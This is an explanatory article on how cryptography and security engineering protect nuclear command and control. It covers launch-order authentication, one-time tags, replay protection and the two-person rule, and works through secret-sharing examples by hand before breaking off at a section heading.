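# Cryptography and computer security as guarantees in nuclear command systems

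## What does a nuclear command system have to do, and what counts as a guarantee?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its nuclear forces. It has to let a country's leader use nuclear weapons on a valid order, stop everyone else from using them, and keep accidents from setting them off. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages and secrets, handles a small part of that work, such as letting a missile crew check that an order is genuine. Computer security and careful weapon engineering handle a few other parts, such as keeping a stolen bomb locked. Specialists can show how good these protections are with a number or a proof, but they can't do the same for the truth of a warning or the judgement of a president.

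### One order, from sensor to weapon

The American system is the best documented, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows an imagined Russian first strike through it. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, officers look for support for the warning from two sensors that work on different physical principles. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, judges whether the warning is valid. A missile from another continent may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for everything that follows, and one from a submarine may leave only a few minutes.

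The command centre at the Pentagon connects the president by secure line with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. These conferences follow a script and come in stages, from weighing the data to coordinating a response to overseeing the transmission of an order. The others advise the president, who alone decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council policy of 1948. To order a strike, the president confirms their identity with codes on a personal card and picks from a set of prepared options.

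Staff at the command centre turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short authenticated order to the forces. They send it over several routes at once, including by satellite and through aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. In each crew, two people together check the message against sealed codes they already hold.

The last step happens at the weapon. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, summarizes the American rule for this step as "authorization, environment, intent". The president or a lawful successor must have authorized the weapon's use. The weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of its delivery, such as the weightlessness of a missile's flight. The officer in command of the aircraft, ship or other unit must unambiguously order its use. Most US weapons have a permissive action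 link, a lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear weapons, divides all this into five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define them roughly as follows:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces.
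- Planning: preparing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: putting into effect decisions to execute, terminate or disable, while preventing unauthorized use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

The order described above passes through monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Planners had written the president's options long before the order, and force management had kept the crews ready. The system's work continues after launch. In a paper for the Nautilus Institute, Harvey includes lasting control of any surviving forces among its tasks.

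Estimates of the size of the American system differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives "what some estimate as 250" separate ground, space and airborne systems, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives "more than 200". The two sources may just count systems differently. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing these systems will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The armed services built this equipment piece by piece over some seventy years, and a proof about one component covers only that component.

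### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, explains that the "always/never rule", as insiders call it, requires a weapon to go off every time the president orders its use and at no other time. Specialists also call the two halves of the rule positive control and negative control. According to Narang (2020), the political scientist Peter Feaver named the problem.

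The halves pull against each other. Suppose a valid order has to pass five checks, and each check wrongly stops one valid order in a hundred. The chance of passing all five is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, about 0.95, so roughly one valid order in twenty fails. Suppose also that each check lets through one false order in ten. If the checks fail independently, a false order gets past all five once in 100,000 tries. Removing checks improves the first figure and ruins the second. (These rates are invented; the real ones are not public.)

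The same conflict has arisen on a larger scale. If only the president can release the arming codes, a rogue officer can do little, which serves "never". But from the late 1970s, Anderson writes, American planners worried that a Soviet strike on the national leadership could leave the arsenal intact but unusable. Britain had the same worry and chose a different arrangement for its missile submarines. The arming material is kept in safes on board, under the control of the boat's officers, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. The officers can therefore fire after London has been destroyed, but if enough of them agreed, they could also fire without authorization while it was still standing.

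Arceneaux argues that this kind of delegation can also create conditions that endanger stability in a crisis, when states give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early on. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes nuclear states moving back and forth between delegation and tight central control, depending on how urgent retaliation seems to them.

Some measures avoid all or most of the trade-off. If every crew can recognize a forged order, the sender can use as many radio routes as the budget allows, which helps meet the "always" requirement and gives a forger hardly any more chance than before. This is much of what cryptography offers a nuclear command system.

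### What makes a claim a guarantee

A guarantee, in the sense used here, has four parts: a property, an adversary (whoever or whatever might break the property), the assumptions under which the property holds, and either a proof or a bound on the chance of failure.

The American design rule for accidents is an example of such a guarantee. Department of Defense standards set a bound of one in a million on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation per credible accident. The property is the absence of a nuclear detonation, which the department defines as a nuclear energy release greater than the explosion of four pounds of TNT. The adversary is the accident, such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike. The stated assumption is that the weapon has not yet received the signals that enable it. A companion rule for normal conditions sets the limit at one in a billion over a weapon's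 lifetime, so the probability for an arsenal of 5,000 weapons is at most five in a million over all their lifetimes together.

These are requirements for designers. Nobody has crash-tested a million warheads to measure how often they detonate, so the evidence has to come from analysis and from tests of the parts, and its strength depends on the assumptions behind the analysis. The weak assumption is usually that failures are independent. The department requires two separate safety switches in each firing set so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. Multiplying their small failure probabilities makes the pair look strong, but the calculation is valid only if no single event disables both.

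If one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking in turn should miss it one time in 100,000, provided their mistakes are independent. Anderson describes a case in which they were not. In 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded cruise missiles onto a bomber for a flight to Louisiana, and six of the missiles carried live nuclear warheads. The US Air Force had about five checks in place, but the storage schedule was out of date, the ground crew did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown them the warheads, the control centre did not check the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not inspect the wing with the live missiles. The plane stood unguarded in Louisiana for nine hours before anyone noticed the warheads. People who know that someone else will check tend to check less, and the airmen had replaced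 the official procedure with an informal one of their own.

The sentence "the system is secure" is too vague to be a guarantee. It could mean that outsiders cannot read the messages, cannot forge them or cannot block them, and a radio link can easily have one of these properties without the other two. It names no adversary, so it could mean safe from an amateur hacker or from the Russian state. No event would show it to be false. Official language is often this vague. For example, the Department of Defense wants NC3 to be "assured, reliable, and resilient". The department says it has translated such words into "specific, measurable, and testable criteria", which would be the beginnings of real guarantees, but its handbook does not include the criteria.

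### Accidents and opponents

Safety concerns accidents, while security concerns an opponent who is determined to bring about the bad outcome. The Department of Defense's definition of safety also covers unauthorized actions, and the department has a third category, use control, for the codes and devices that block deliberate misuse. It acknowledges that the American nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of "surety", its word for these categories together. The simpler distinction between accidents and opponents is still the better one to use, because a probability means something different in each case.

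A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from a weapon's firing circuits until it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. Engineers choose the pattern so that lightning or static electricity will almost never produce it, and the department puts the chance of accidental activation at far less than one in a million. That figure doesn't apply to a thief who has learned the pattern and has equipment to send it, because the switch will work for him. Anderson gives the size of such a signal as 22 bits, or about four million possible patterns. That is enough to protect against accidents, but a laptop can list them all in a moment, although the switch makes trying them all harder by locking up after a wrong pattern. A safety engineer can therefore often work with averages over the accidents a weapon might encounter, but a security engineer has to assume that the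 opponent will find and exploit the worst case.

### Keys, tags and signatures

Cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the whole design and lacks only the key, a secret value such as a long random number. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century maxim that a system's security must depend on its key and not on the secrecy of its design.

The most important tool for nuclear orders is the authentication tag. The sender and receiver share a key. The sender computes the tag, a short value, from the message and the key, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the two values. If someone has altered the message in transit, the values will almost certainly differ, and a forger without the key can do little better than guess. Against a well-designed six-digit tag, one guess succeeds with probability one in a million. This figure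 is similar to the one for the strong link, but it holds even against an opponent who has studied the scheme for years.

Anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both ends hold the same key. A digital signature avoids this problem. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. Anderson describes seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban, buried on the territory of a state that might want to cheat. The two sides had no third party they both trusted, and the sensors produced about 100 million bits of data a day, so the designers chose signatures over one-time tags. They also had the sensor package generate its own private key after both sides had sealed the package, so that neither side could later claim that a defector had forged a signature.

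Signatures rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Weapons designers also want these functions for managing unlock codes. A technician who changes a bomb's battery needs a code to unlock that bomb, and the president's system may need a master code that unlocks many. If designers use a one-way function to derive each bomb's code from the master code, a technician who knows one bomb's code cannot work out the master code.

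"Infeasible" is a weaker claim than "impossible". Mathematicians have not proved that any function is truly one-way, so signatures have computational security, which lasts only as long as a certain mathematical problem stays too hard to solve. Some authentication tags can have unconditional security if the two sides use each key only once, meaning that better computers or new mathematics would not improve a forger's chance of success. This requires a supply of fresh secret keys, which someone has to deliver in advance and guard until use. That is a heavy burden for a bank with millions of payments a day, but a much lighter one for orders that are short and have so far never come. Anderson expects any complete nuclear system to end up with a mixture of both kinds of security.

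A machine-learning model is a program that developers train on examples instead of writing to a specification. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. Hays reports that developers are exploring such models for early warning, for instance to tell a real missile from space debris or reflected sunlight.

### What outsiders can know

A surprising amount of this is public. American law once treated any idea about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone had it, but in the early 1980s researchers began publishing work on authentication codes at scientific conferences. According to Anderson, the benefits of open review outweighed the advantage an opponent would get from knowing broadly how things work. The United States also had a reason to let other states, even potentially hostile ones, learn how to control their weapons well.

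According to Hays, the government classifies the directives under which it certifies NC3 equipment, as well as official information about alert levels, and has released no details of modern permissive action links. Earlier editions of the Pentagon handbook contained more about emergency action messages than the current one does. But the Nautilus Institute obtained a 2020 Strategic Command instruction under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026, a different author from Hays) finds that the instruction treats NC3 as a testable system and gives a reliability figure for crew procedures, so the military does quantify at least part of "always". Official policy statements may become scarcer. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) notes that the last formal Nuclear Posture Review dates from 2022 and that the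 Pentagon is now conducting a less formal strategy review instead.

Other nuclear states publish far less than the United States. Narang writes that in most cases outsiders have "simply inferred" a state's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* describes China as fitting modern technology into a much simpler system than the American one, and finds North Korea's hard to assess at all. Nearly all the evidence is therefore American, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. A proof about a published authentication scheme is as valid in China as in the United States, but outsiders usually cannot check whether either country has built the scheme correctly or uses it at all.

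## How does a crew know that a launch order is genuine?

An American missile crew, which never hears from the president directly, treats a launch order as genuine if the codes in the message match the sealed codes in its safe. The US government keeps the mathematics behind these codes secret, but researchers have published schemes that serve the same purpose, and anyone can work through the simplest by hand.

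### From the president's card to the crew's safe

The president's card, nicknamed "the biscuit", is reportedly a piece of plastic the size of an index card with a random code on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a machine at the National Security Agency generates the code daily. When the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre issues a challenge and the president replies from the card. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) calls the codes "Gold Codes" and, in a timeline of the American response to a Russian attack, allows half a minute for the exchange.

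The card that the president carries, often called "the nuclear codes", only identifies the president, or strictly speaking whoever has the card. It can't launch or unlock anything. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, the FBI had to recover his card from a hospital trash can. Bill Clinton reportedly lost the codes for months, which is hard to reconcile with a code that changes daily. A thief with the card would still have to reach the command centre over a secure line and pass for the president in conversation, so people do part of the checking.

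The decision goes first to what Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, calls the "first tier". Depending on the circumstances, this could be the secretary of defense, the head of Strategic Command, the colonel on duty at the Pentagon's command centre or an officer in an airborne command post. Staff then write the emergency action message, which is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the time of launch, authentication codes and unlock codes. Blair gives the same contents and nearly the same length, though the two accounts may well share sources. In his timeline, writing and sending the message takes two minutes, and the crews take two more to authenticate it.

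Crews keep the codes for authenticating a launch order on sealed authenticator cards in a locked safe. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, recalls a night on alert in Montana during the Cold War when his crew received an emergency message to get ready to fire. The two men opened the safe, took out the launch keys and the codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both crew members to authenticate an execution order before they start to enable or launch a missile. One may normally sleep on duty, but both must be awake whenever the authenticator container is unlocked with the authenticators inside. Even in an emergency, when the rules allow many deviations, no one may expend a weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order.

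*An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a book chapter on the launch process, describes a message that is encrypted and cryptographically authenticated, but that people at the launch site check by largely physical means. That makes the check fairly hard to hack.

The crew's check shows that the message came from someone with the command centre's codes, but not that the president gave the order. If the Federation of American Scientists is right, nothing from the president's card is passed on to the crew, and the only link between the check of the president's identity and the crew's check is the staff who hear the president and write the message. Secret sharing, which splits a key among several people, is one way to limit how far a system has to trust such a group. An official article, Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, suggests a different arrangement, in which the National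 Security Agency and Strategic Command provide the codes for enabling and launching a missile "to the president and to missileers". This may just be loose wording, but the public record doesn't settle it.

### Codes that unlock the weapons

A crew uses authentication codes to decide whether to obey a launch order. Unlock codes go into equipment that won't work without them, whatever the crew has decided. The two kinds of code are easy to confuse because they reportedly arrive in the same message.

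The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes several unlocking systems. Permissive action links are inside the warheads. A "Code Enable System" does a similar job for bombs and cruise missiles, and a "Positive Enable System" requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch. According to War on the Rocks, when a president picks a limited strike, a selective code goes out that unlocks only certain missiles. In Wiese's article, an officer compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. Firing it then takes launch votes from two separate crews. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* also describes communication codes and "inhibit" codes, which other crews can use to block an erroneous launch.

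Blair (2015) says that before 1977, Minuteman crews had to set the unlock panel in their launch centre to eight zeroes before turning their keys, and that the crews knew this code. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. If Blair is right, a crew could still tell a real order from a fake one, as long as the authentication codes stayed secret, but the panel would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch without an order.

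### Inventing an order and changing one

Comparing code words is a weak check on its own. A forger inventing an order would have to guess the code word, but the comparison would not detect that someone had intercepted a real order and changed the target without changing the code word.

Encrypting an order doesn't necessarily prevent someone from altering it. Say the command centre hides plan number 4 by adding a secret number, 9, and sending the remainder after division by 11, which is 2. A forger who knows that the plan was 4 adds 3 to the transmitted number, changing it to 5. The crew subtracts 9, again working with remainders, and gets plan 7. The public accounts don't explain how the American system ties its authentication codes to the rest of the message.

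In what cryptographers call an impersonation attack, a forger sends a false message without having seen a real one. In a substitution attack, the forger intercepts a valid message and replaces it with a different one. *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking* (Liu and Mahdavifar, 2026) defines both attacks against a forger who has unlimited computing power and lacks only the key.

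A scheme can resist one attack and fail completely against the other. Anderson gives a toy example in *Nuclear Command and Control*, in which a commander sends either "Attack Russia" or "Attack China" as a number from 000 to 999. The secret key determines which order is even and which is odd, as well as the remainder that every genuine number must leave when divided by 337. If the key makes Russia even and the remainder 12, the only valid numbers are 012 and 686 for Russia and 349 for China.

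A forger who has seen nothing has to guess the remainder, so any number they send has a 1 in 337 chance of passing. They also can't choose the target, because they don't know which country "even" stands for.

Suppose the forger intercepts 12 and knows that the commander meant Russia. The forger adds 337 and sends 349. The remainder is still 12, but adding an odd number has made the message odd, so the subordinate reads a valid order to attack China. This works every time. The forger has learned the whole key from a single message and its meaning.

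### A tag that works once

The standard repair uses an authentication tag that depends on the order, with enough secret material that one example doesn't give the key away. Give each possible order a number m, starting from 0, and choose a prime number p that is at least as large as the number of orders. The key is a pair of random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1. The sender computes

tag = a·m + b mod p

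where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The order itself can travel in the clear, with the tag next to it.

With p = 11, a = 3 and b = 5, order 4 gets the tag 6, the remainder when 3 × 4 + 5 = 17 is divided by 11. Order 7 gets the tag 4, the remainder from 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. A forger who has seen no tagged orders and wants to send order 7 has to guess among eleven equally likely tags.

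Suppose the forger intercepts order 4 with its tag 6 and wants to turn it into order 7. They know that 4a + b leaves 6, which rules out most keys. But for every value of a there is still exactly one b that fits, so eleven keys remain, and each of them gives a different tag for order 7:

| a | b | Tag for order 4 | Tag for order 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
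| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The real key is the row with a = 3, but the forger can't use the intercepted message to tell it from the other rows. The last column contains every number from 0 to 10 once, so the forger's chance is still 1 in 11. This security is called unconditional because even a faster computer wouldn't help the forger, who has already worked out everything that the message reveals.

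It matters that 11 is prime. If the sender used 10 instead, changing order 2 into order 7 would change the tag by 5a mod 10, which is 0 when a is even and 5 when a is odd, so a forger who guessed between the two would succeed half the time.

The guarantee covers one order per key. Suppose the commander uses the same key for two orders, and the forger sees tag 6 on order 4 and tag 4 on order 7. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3a = 4 − 6 = −2, which is the same as 9 when counting in remainders of 11. So a = 3, and then b = 5. The forger can now compute the correct tag for any order, such as tag 10 for order 9.

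Other schemes share this weakness. *Artificial-Noise-Aided Message Authentication Codes with Information-Theoretic Security* (2015) includes a proof that if a scheme of this kind is the best possible against a forger who has seen one message, it is certain to fail against a forger who has seen two under the same key. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* compares the rule against reusing a key to that of the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable only if each key is used once.

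Ordinary message authentication codes, which banks and websites use, don't have this restriction. Johansson explains in *Authentication codes* that one key can serve for many messages, but the protection no longer holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### How many keys it takes

*Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974), by Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, introduced the theory with the example of a casino owner whose manager under-reports the slot machines' takings and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that uses a secret key to encrypt the day's takings and punches the result onto paper tape, which the manager has to mail in. The manager knows the true takings, the method and the encrypted result. If he can work out the key from these, he can encrypt a false total undetected. The owner therefore needs a scheme in which many different keys could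 have produced the same tape from the same takings.

This need for spare keys puts a floor under the forger's chances. Write P_I for the best possible chance of impersonation and P_S for the best possible chance of substitution. Gustavus Simmons, who later gave the theory its general form, showed that for any scheme whatever

P_I × P_S ≥ 1 / (number of keys).

The larger of the two chances must therefore be at least 1 divided by the square root of the number of keys. Johansson derives this from two limits. The chance of impersonation can be small only if a valid message reveals a lot about the key, since otherwise it wouldn't show that the sender had the key. The chance of substitution can be small only if a lot about the key remains unknown after the forger has seen a message, so the key must hold enough information for both.

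Anderson's scheme has 2 × 337 = 674 keys, and the square root of 674 is about 26, so no scheme with that many keys can keep a forger's chance of success below about 1 in 26 for both impersonation and substitution. Nearly all the protection his scheme provides is against impersonation, and none is against substitution. The repaired scheme has 11 × 11 = 121 keys and limits the forger's chance to 1 in 11 for both attacks, the lowest possible with 121 keys.

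Real use requires larger numbers. A 20-bit tag has about a million possible values, and the matching key is two random 20-bit numbers, or 40 bits in all. A forger then has roughly a one in a million chance of succeeding with either attack.

The simple formula covers only about a million different orders, though, and a 150-character message can say far more than that. A longer message needs a longer formula. The sender cuts the message into k blocks, m₁ to m_k, and computes

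tag = m₁·a + m₂·a² + … + m_k·aᵏ + b mod p.

The key is still a and b, but the chance of substitution rises to k in p, because an equation of degree k can have up to k solutions. At 8 bits per character, 150 characters make 1,200 bits, or 60 blocks of 20 bits, so the forger's chance of substitution is as high as 1 in 17,000. Lengthening the tag to 26 bits brings the chance back down to about 1 in 1.4 million and lengthens the key to 52 bits.

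These chances are per attempt, and a forger with a radio can make many attempts. If each false message takes about 24 seconds to send, trying half of the million possible tags takes around five months. A crew that received so many bad launch orders would presumably report them. If the crew discarded a key after each bad tag to prevent repeated guesses, a forger could use up their keys by sending false messages and leave them unable to check a real order.

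Since nobody can beat the lower bounds, researchers look for more efficient ways to reach them. Liu and Mahdavifar build tags with the error-correcting encoders that many radios already contain. *A class of asymptotically optimal authentication codes with secrecy* (2026) presents codes that both hide and authenticate the message, and that get arbitrarily close to the bounds as their parameters grow.

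### Old orders sent again

A forger who can't make a valid message may still be able to copy one. The definition of substitution excludes forwarding an intercepted message unchanged because, as Liu and Mahdavifar note, the receiver always accepts it. Recording a genuine message and sending it again later is called replay, and for a launch order it could be as bad as a forgery. For example, after the president orders a strike and the war ends, an enemy or a third country could broadcast the old order to a submarine that has reloaded.

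Fresh keys prevent this. After the crew accepts an order, they cross out its key and move to the next one on the list. If the next key is a = 8 and b = 2, order 4 needs the tag 8 × 4 + 2 = 34, which leaves 1 when divided by 11, so the recorded tag of 6 fails. In general, an old order has a 1 in 11 chance of passing under a new random key, which is no better than a guess.

The sender and the crew must use the same key for each order. If a submarine misses one order, its crew will check the next one against the wrong key and reject it, which is a failure of "always". The sender can avoid this by numbering the keys and putting the number in the message. The crew accepts any number higher than the last one used, then crosses out every key up to and including that one. The command centre deliberately sends copies of the same order over several routes, and the crew treats them all as a single order.

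Using a new key for each order doesn't stop an attacker from delaying a genuine one. If the attacker records the order while blocking it, the crew's key remains unused, and the crew will accept the recording if the attacker sends it hours later. The sender therefore has to include the time in the part of the message that the authentication tag covers, or let each key expire on a schedule. The American message reportedly includes a launch time, and a code that the National Security Agency changes daily would expire by itself.

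Cryptographic authentication doesn't protect against mistakes by people who hold the real keys. Blair mentions that Strategic Command once mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. He doesn't explain how the mistake was discovered or which codes the message carried. Separate keys for exercises would help if the sender only mislabelled the message, because its authentication tag would fail under the crew's real key. They would not help if the sender's equipment attached a tag made with the real key.

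### Short tags for slow radio

If orders were digitally signed, an enemy who captured a submarine would find nothing aboard with which to forge orders to the rest of the fleet, and crews could check many orders with one public key. But signatures are long and radio that reaches a submerged submarine is slow, so a signed order would take longer to receive.

The slowest link was extremely low frequency radio, which penetrates deep into seawater. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reports a rate of about one bit a minute. At that rate, a 20-bit tag would take 20 minutes to send. A single signature from ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the American standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, is 4,627 bytes (37,016 bits) long and would take about 26 days.

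The United States no longer has a system of this kind. According to CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, the Navy shut down its transmitters in 2004, and the radio links to nuclear forces now start at very low frequency, the next useful band up. At one bit a minute, the system was too slow for the main message, since 150 characters would have taken 20 hours to send.

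For a faster link, assume 50 bits a second, a round number chosen for the arithmetic:

| What the sender transmits | Bits | At 1 bit a minute | At 50 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time tag | 20 | 20 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 150-character message | 1,200 | 20 hours | 24 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | 37,016 | 26 days | 12 minutes |

Twelve minutes is still far too long if missiles may arrive in fifteen. The signature would also be about thirty times as long as the message, leaving that much more data for noise and jamming to corrupt. The problem mostly disappears on a satellite link that carries thousands of bits a second, so the argument for short tags applies only to the slow backup routes.

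Signatures have to be long because anyone with the public key can check them. A forger can privately test billions of guesses a second and transmit only one that works. If checking a tag requires a secret key, the forger can test a guess only by sending it to the crew, so a 20-bit tag can be enough. Ordinary message authentication codes also permit short tags. One-time tags also need a stock of fresh keys, but the stock is small. At 40 bits per short order, keys for 925 orders would fit in 4,627 bytes, the size of one ML-DSA-87 signature.

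### What a valid tag proves

If the keys are random, secret and used once, a valid tag shows that the message came from someone who holds the key (origin), that nobody changed it on the way (integrity), and that it isn't a copy of an order the crew has already accepted (freshness). There remains a small, known chance that a forger guessed the tag. Ruling out long delays also requires a time or an expiry date in the message. If someone steals a key, all these guarantees fail without warning, because the thief can make valid tags too.

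A valid tag does not show that the order is lawful. American service members must refuse illegal orders, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that launch officers in an underground bunker have effectively no information about why an order came, so they cannot judge whether it is legal. They presume that an order from the proper authority is. Only the officers at the command centre and the commander of Strategic Command are likely to know enough to object. Even at that level, the Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

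An authentication tag also cannot show that an order is wise. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, while current proposals focus on preventing an unwise first strike by the president. In 1974 the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon ordered a launch, though they had no obligation to follow that instruction. Authentication codes could not have provided this check, because an order from Nixon would have been genuine.

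A crew can't tell from the launch message whether the order is based on a mistake. The message reportedly contains a plan, a time and some codes, but no reason for the strike. If a president ordered retaliation for an attack that wasn't happening, the codes would match and the crew would see the same message as in a real war.

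## How is control divided so that no one person or code is enough?

An authentication tag shows that someone with the right key sent an order, so it matters who holds the keys. If only one person has them, an enemy can disable the arsenal by killing that person, but if many officers each have a full set, any one of them could start a war. Nuclear states therefore divide control among several people, and cryptographers have found ways to split a code so that a set number of holders can use it together but any smaller group cannot.

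### The two-person rule

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American aircraft carrier. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, firing it required the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

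Some American weapons had less protection at the time. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reported that planes in Germany and Turkey stood ready with American nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany told inspectors he would shoot the pilot if he suddenly took off, and one of the inspectors, the weapons scientist Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

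The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) describes the American military's current "two-person concept" as a way to limit and detect opportunities for one person alone to make a mistake or do something unauthorized. Some areas are "no-lone zones", which nobody may enter alone. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, and must then step in. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* gives the example of launch keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

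The U.S. Air Force's missile safety rules also divide the codes so that no individual, courier team or installation team may have access to any combination that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. If a single launch centre sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives other centres a chance to notice and cancel it. This suggests that the command takes effect if nobody cancels it, which would allow the last surviving crew to carry out a valid order. In peacetime, if only one centre can still control a squadron's missiles, its launch panel is allowed to contain only the code for blocking a launch.

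These rules bind everyone below the president, who can still order a strike alone.

### Britain's letters of last resort

The British prime minister also has sole authority, but Britain has detailed plans for losing the prime minister. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy for the British command system, explains in *United Kingdom* that the prime minister can appoint deputies in a crisis to take over the decision if the prime minister dies. Two operators handle the order at every stage. Officers encode it in the prime minister's presence with two separate sets of cryptographic material, and two officers on the submarine, neither of them the captain, decode it with matching sets.

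If an attack destroys the government and its transmitters, the submarine's captain can open a letter that the prime minister wrote soon after taking office. Forces News describes identical handwritten letters on all four submarines, each in a safe inside another safe. The Independent cites the historian Peter Hennessy, who says the prime minister typically has four options: retaliate, don't retaliate, join an ally's forces, or leave the decision to the captain. Only the prime minister knows which option the letters contain. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in 2026, he had to write new letters. tompashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports a reply stating that the Ministry of Defence holds no information on the options.

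Before opening the letter, the captain must complete a long series of checks to establish that Britain has been destroyed. The letter contains a decision but no code needed for launch. Gower writes that British missiles have no permissive action links, so each submarine must sail with all the information it needs to launch.

### Splitting a code

A government that wants a coded lock as well must make sure the code is still available if the leader dies. It could cut a 12-digit code in half and give six digits to each of two people, but a thief who stole one half would have only a million possibilities to try instead of a trillion. A better method is to give each person a random number, with the two numbers adding up to the code. One number alone reveals nothing about the code, but if either holder dies, the code is lost. Extra copies of the numbers solve that problem but make the code easier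 to steal.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. For every group of five, there must be at least one lock they can't open, and each of the other six scientists must have its key. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution replaces the locks with algebra. (G. R. Blakley independently published a different method the same year.) Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line

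f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The holders' shares are the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). The values 2 and 5 are the remainders of 13 and 16.

The first two holders can subtract their values to find the slope. They get 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 when counting in remainders of 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third holders get a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 in remainders of 11, over two steps, so their slope is also 3 and they find the same secret.

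The first holder alone can't narrow down the secret. The share (1, 10) fits a secret of 7 with slope 3, but it also fits 0 with slope 10, 1 with slope 9, and so on up to 10 with slope 0. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 secrets remain equally likely. This security is unconditional, like that of the one-time tag.

To require three holders for recovery, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line. In general, a threshold of k holders needs a curve of degree k − 1. A real scheme would use a much larger prime than 11, but each share is still no longer than the secret. The dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new random curve through the same starting point. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief has to steal enough shares from the same issue.

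The basic scheme assumes that holders tell the truth. Suppose the second holder hands in 3 instead of 2. The slope becomes 3 − 10 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11, and the secret comes out as 10 − 4 = 6, so the lock stays shut. The liar knows that the false share made the answer too low by 1 and can work out that the real secret is 7, but the honest holder can't. More elaborate schemes let holders check each other's shares. The scheme also requires trust in the dealer, who knows the whole secret, and in the device that puts it back together.

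### Ministers and generals

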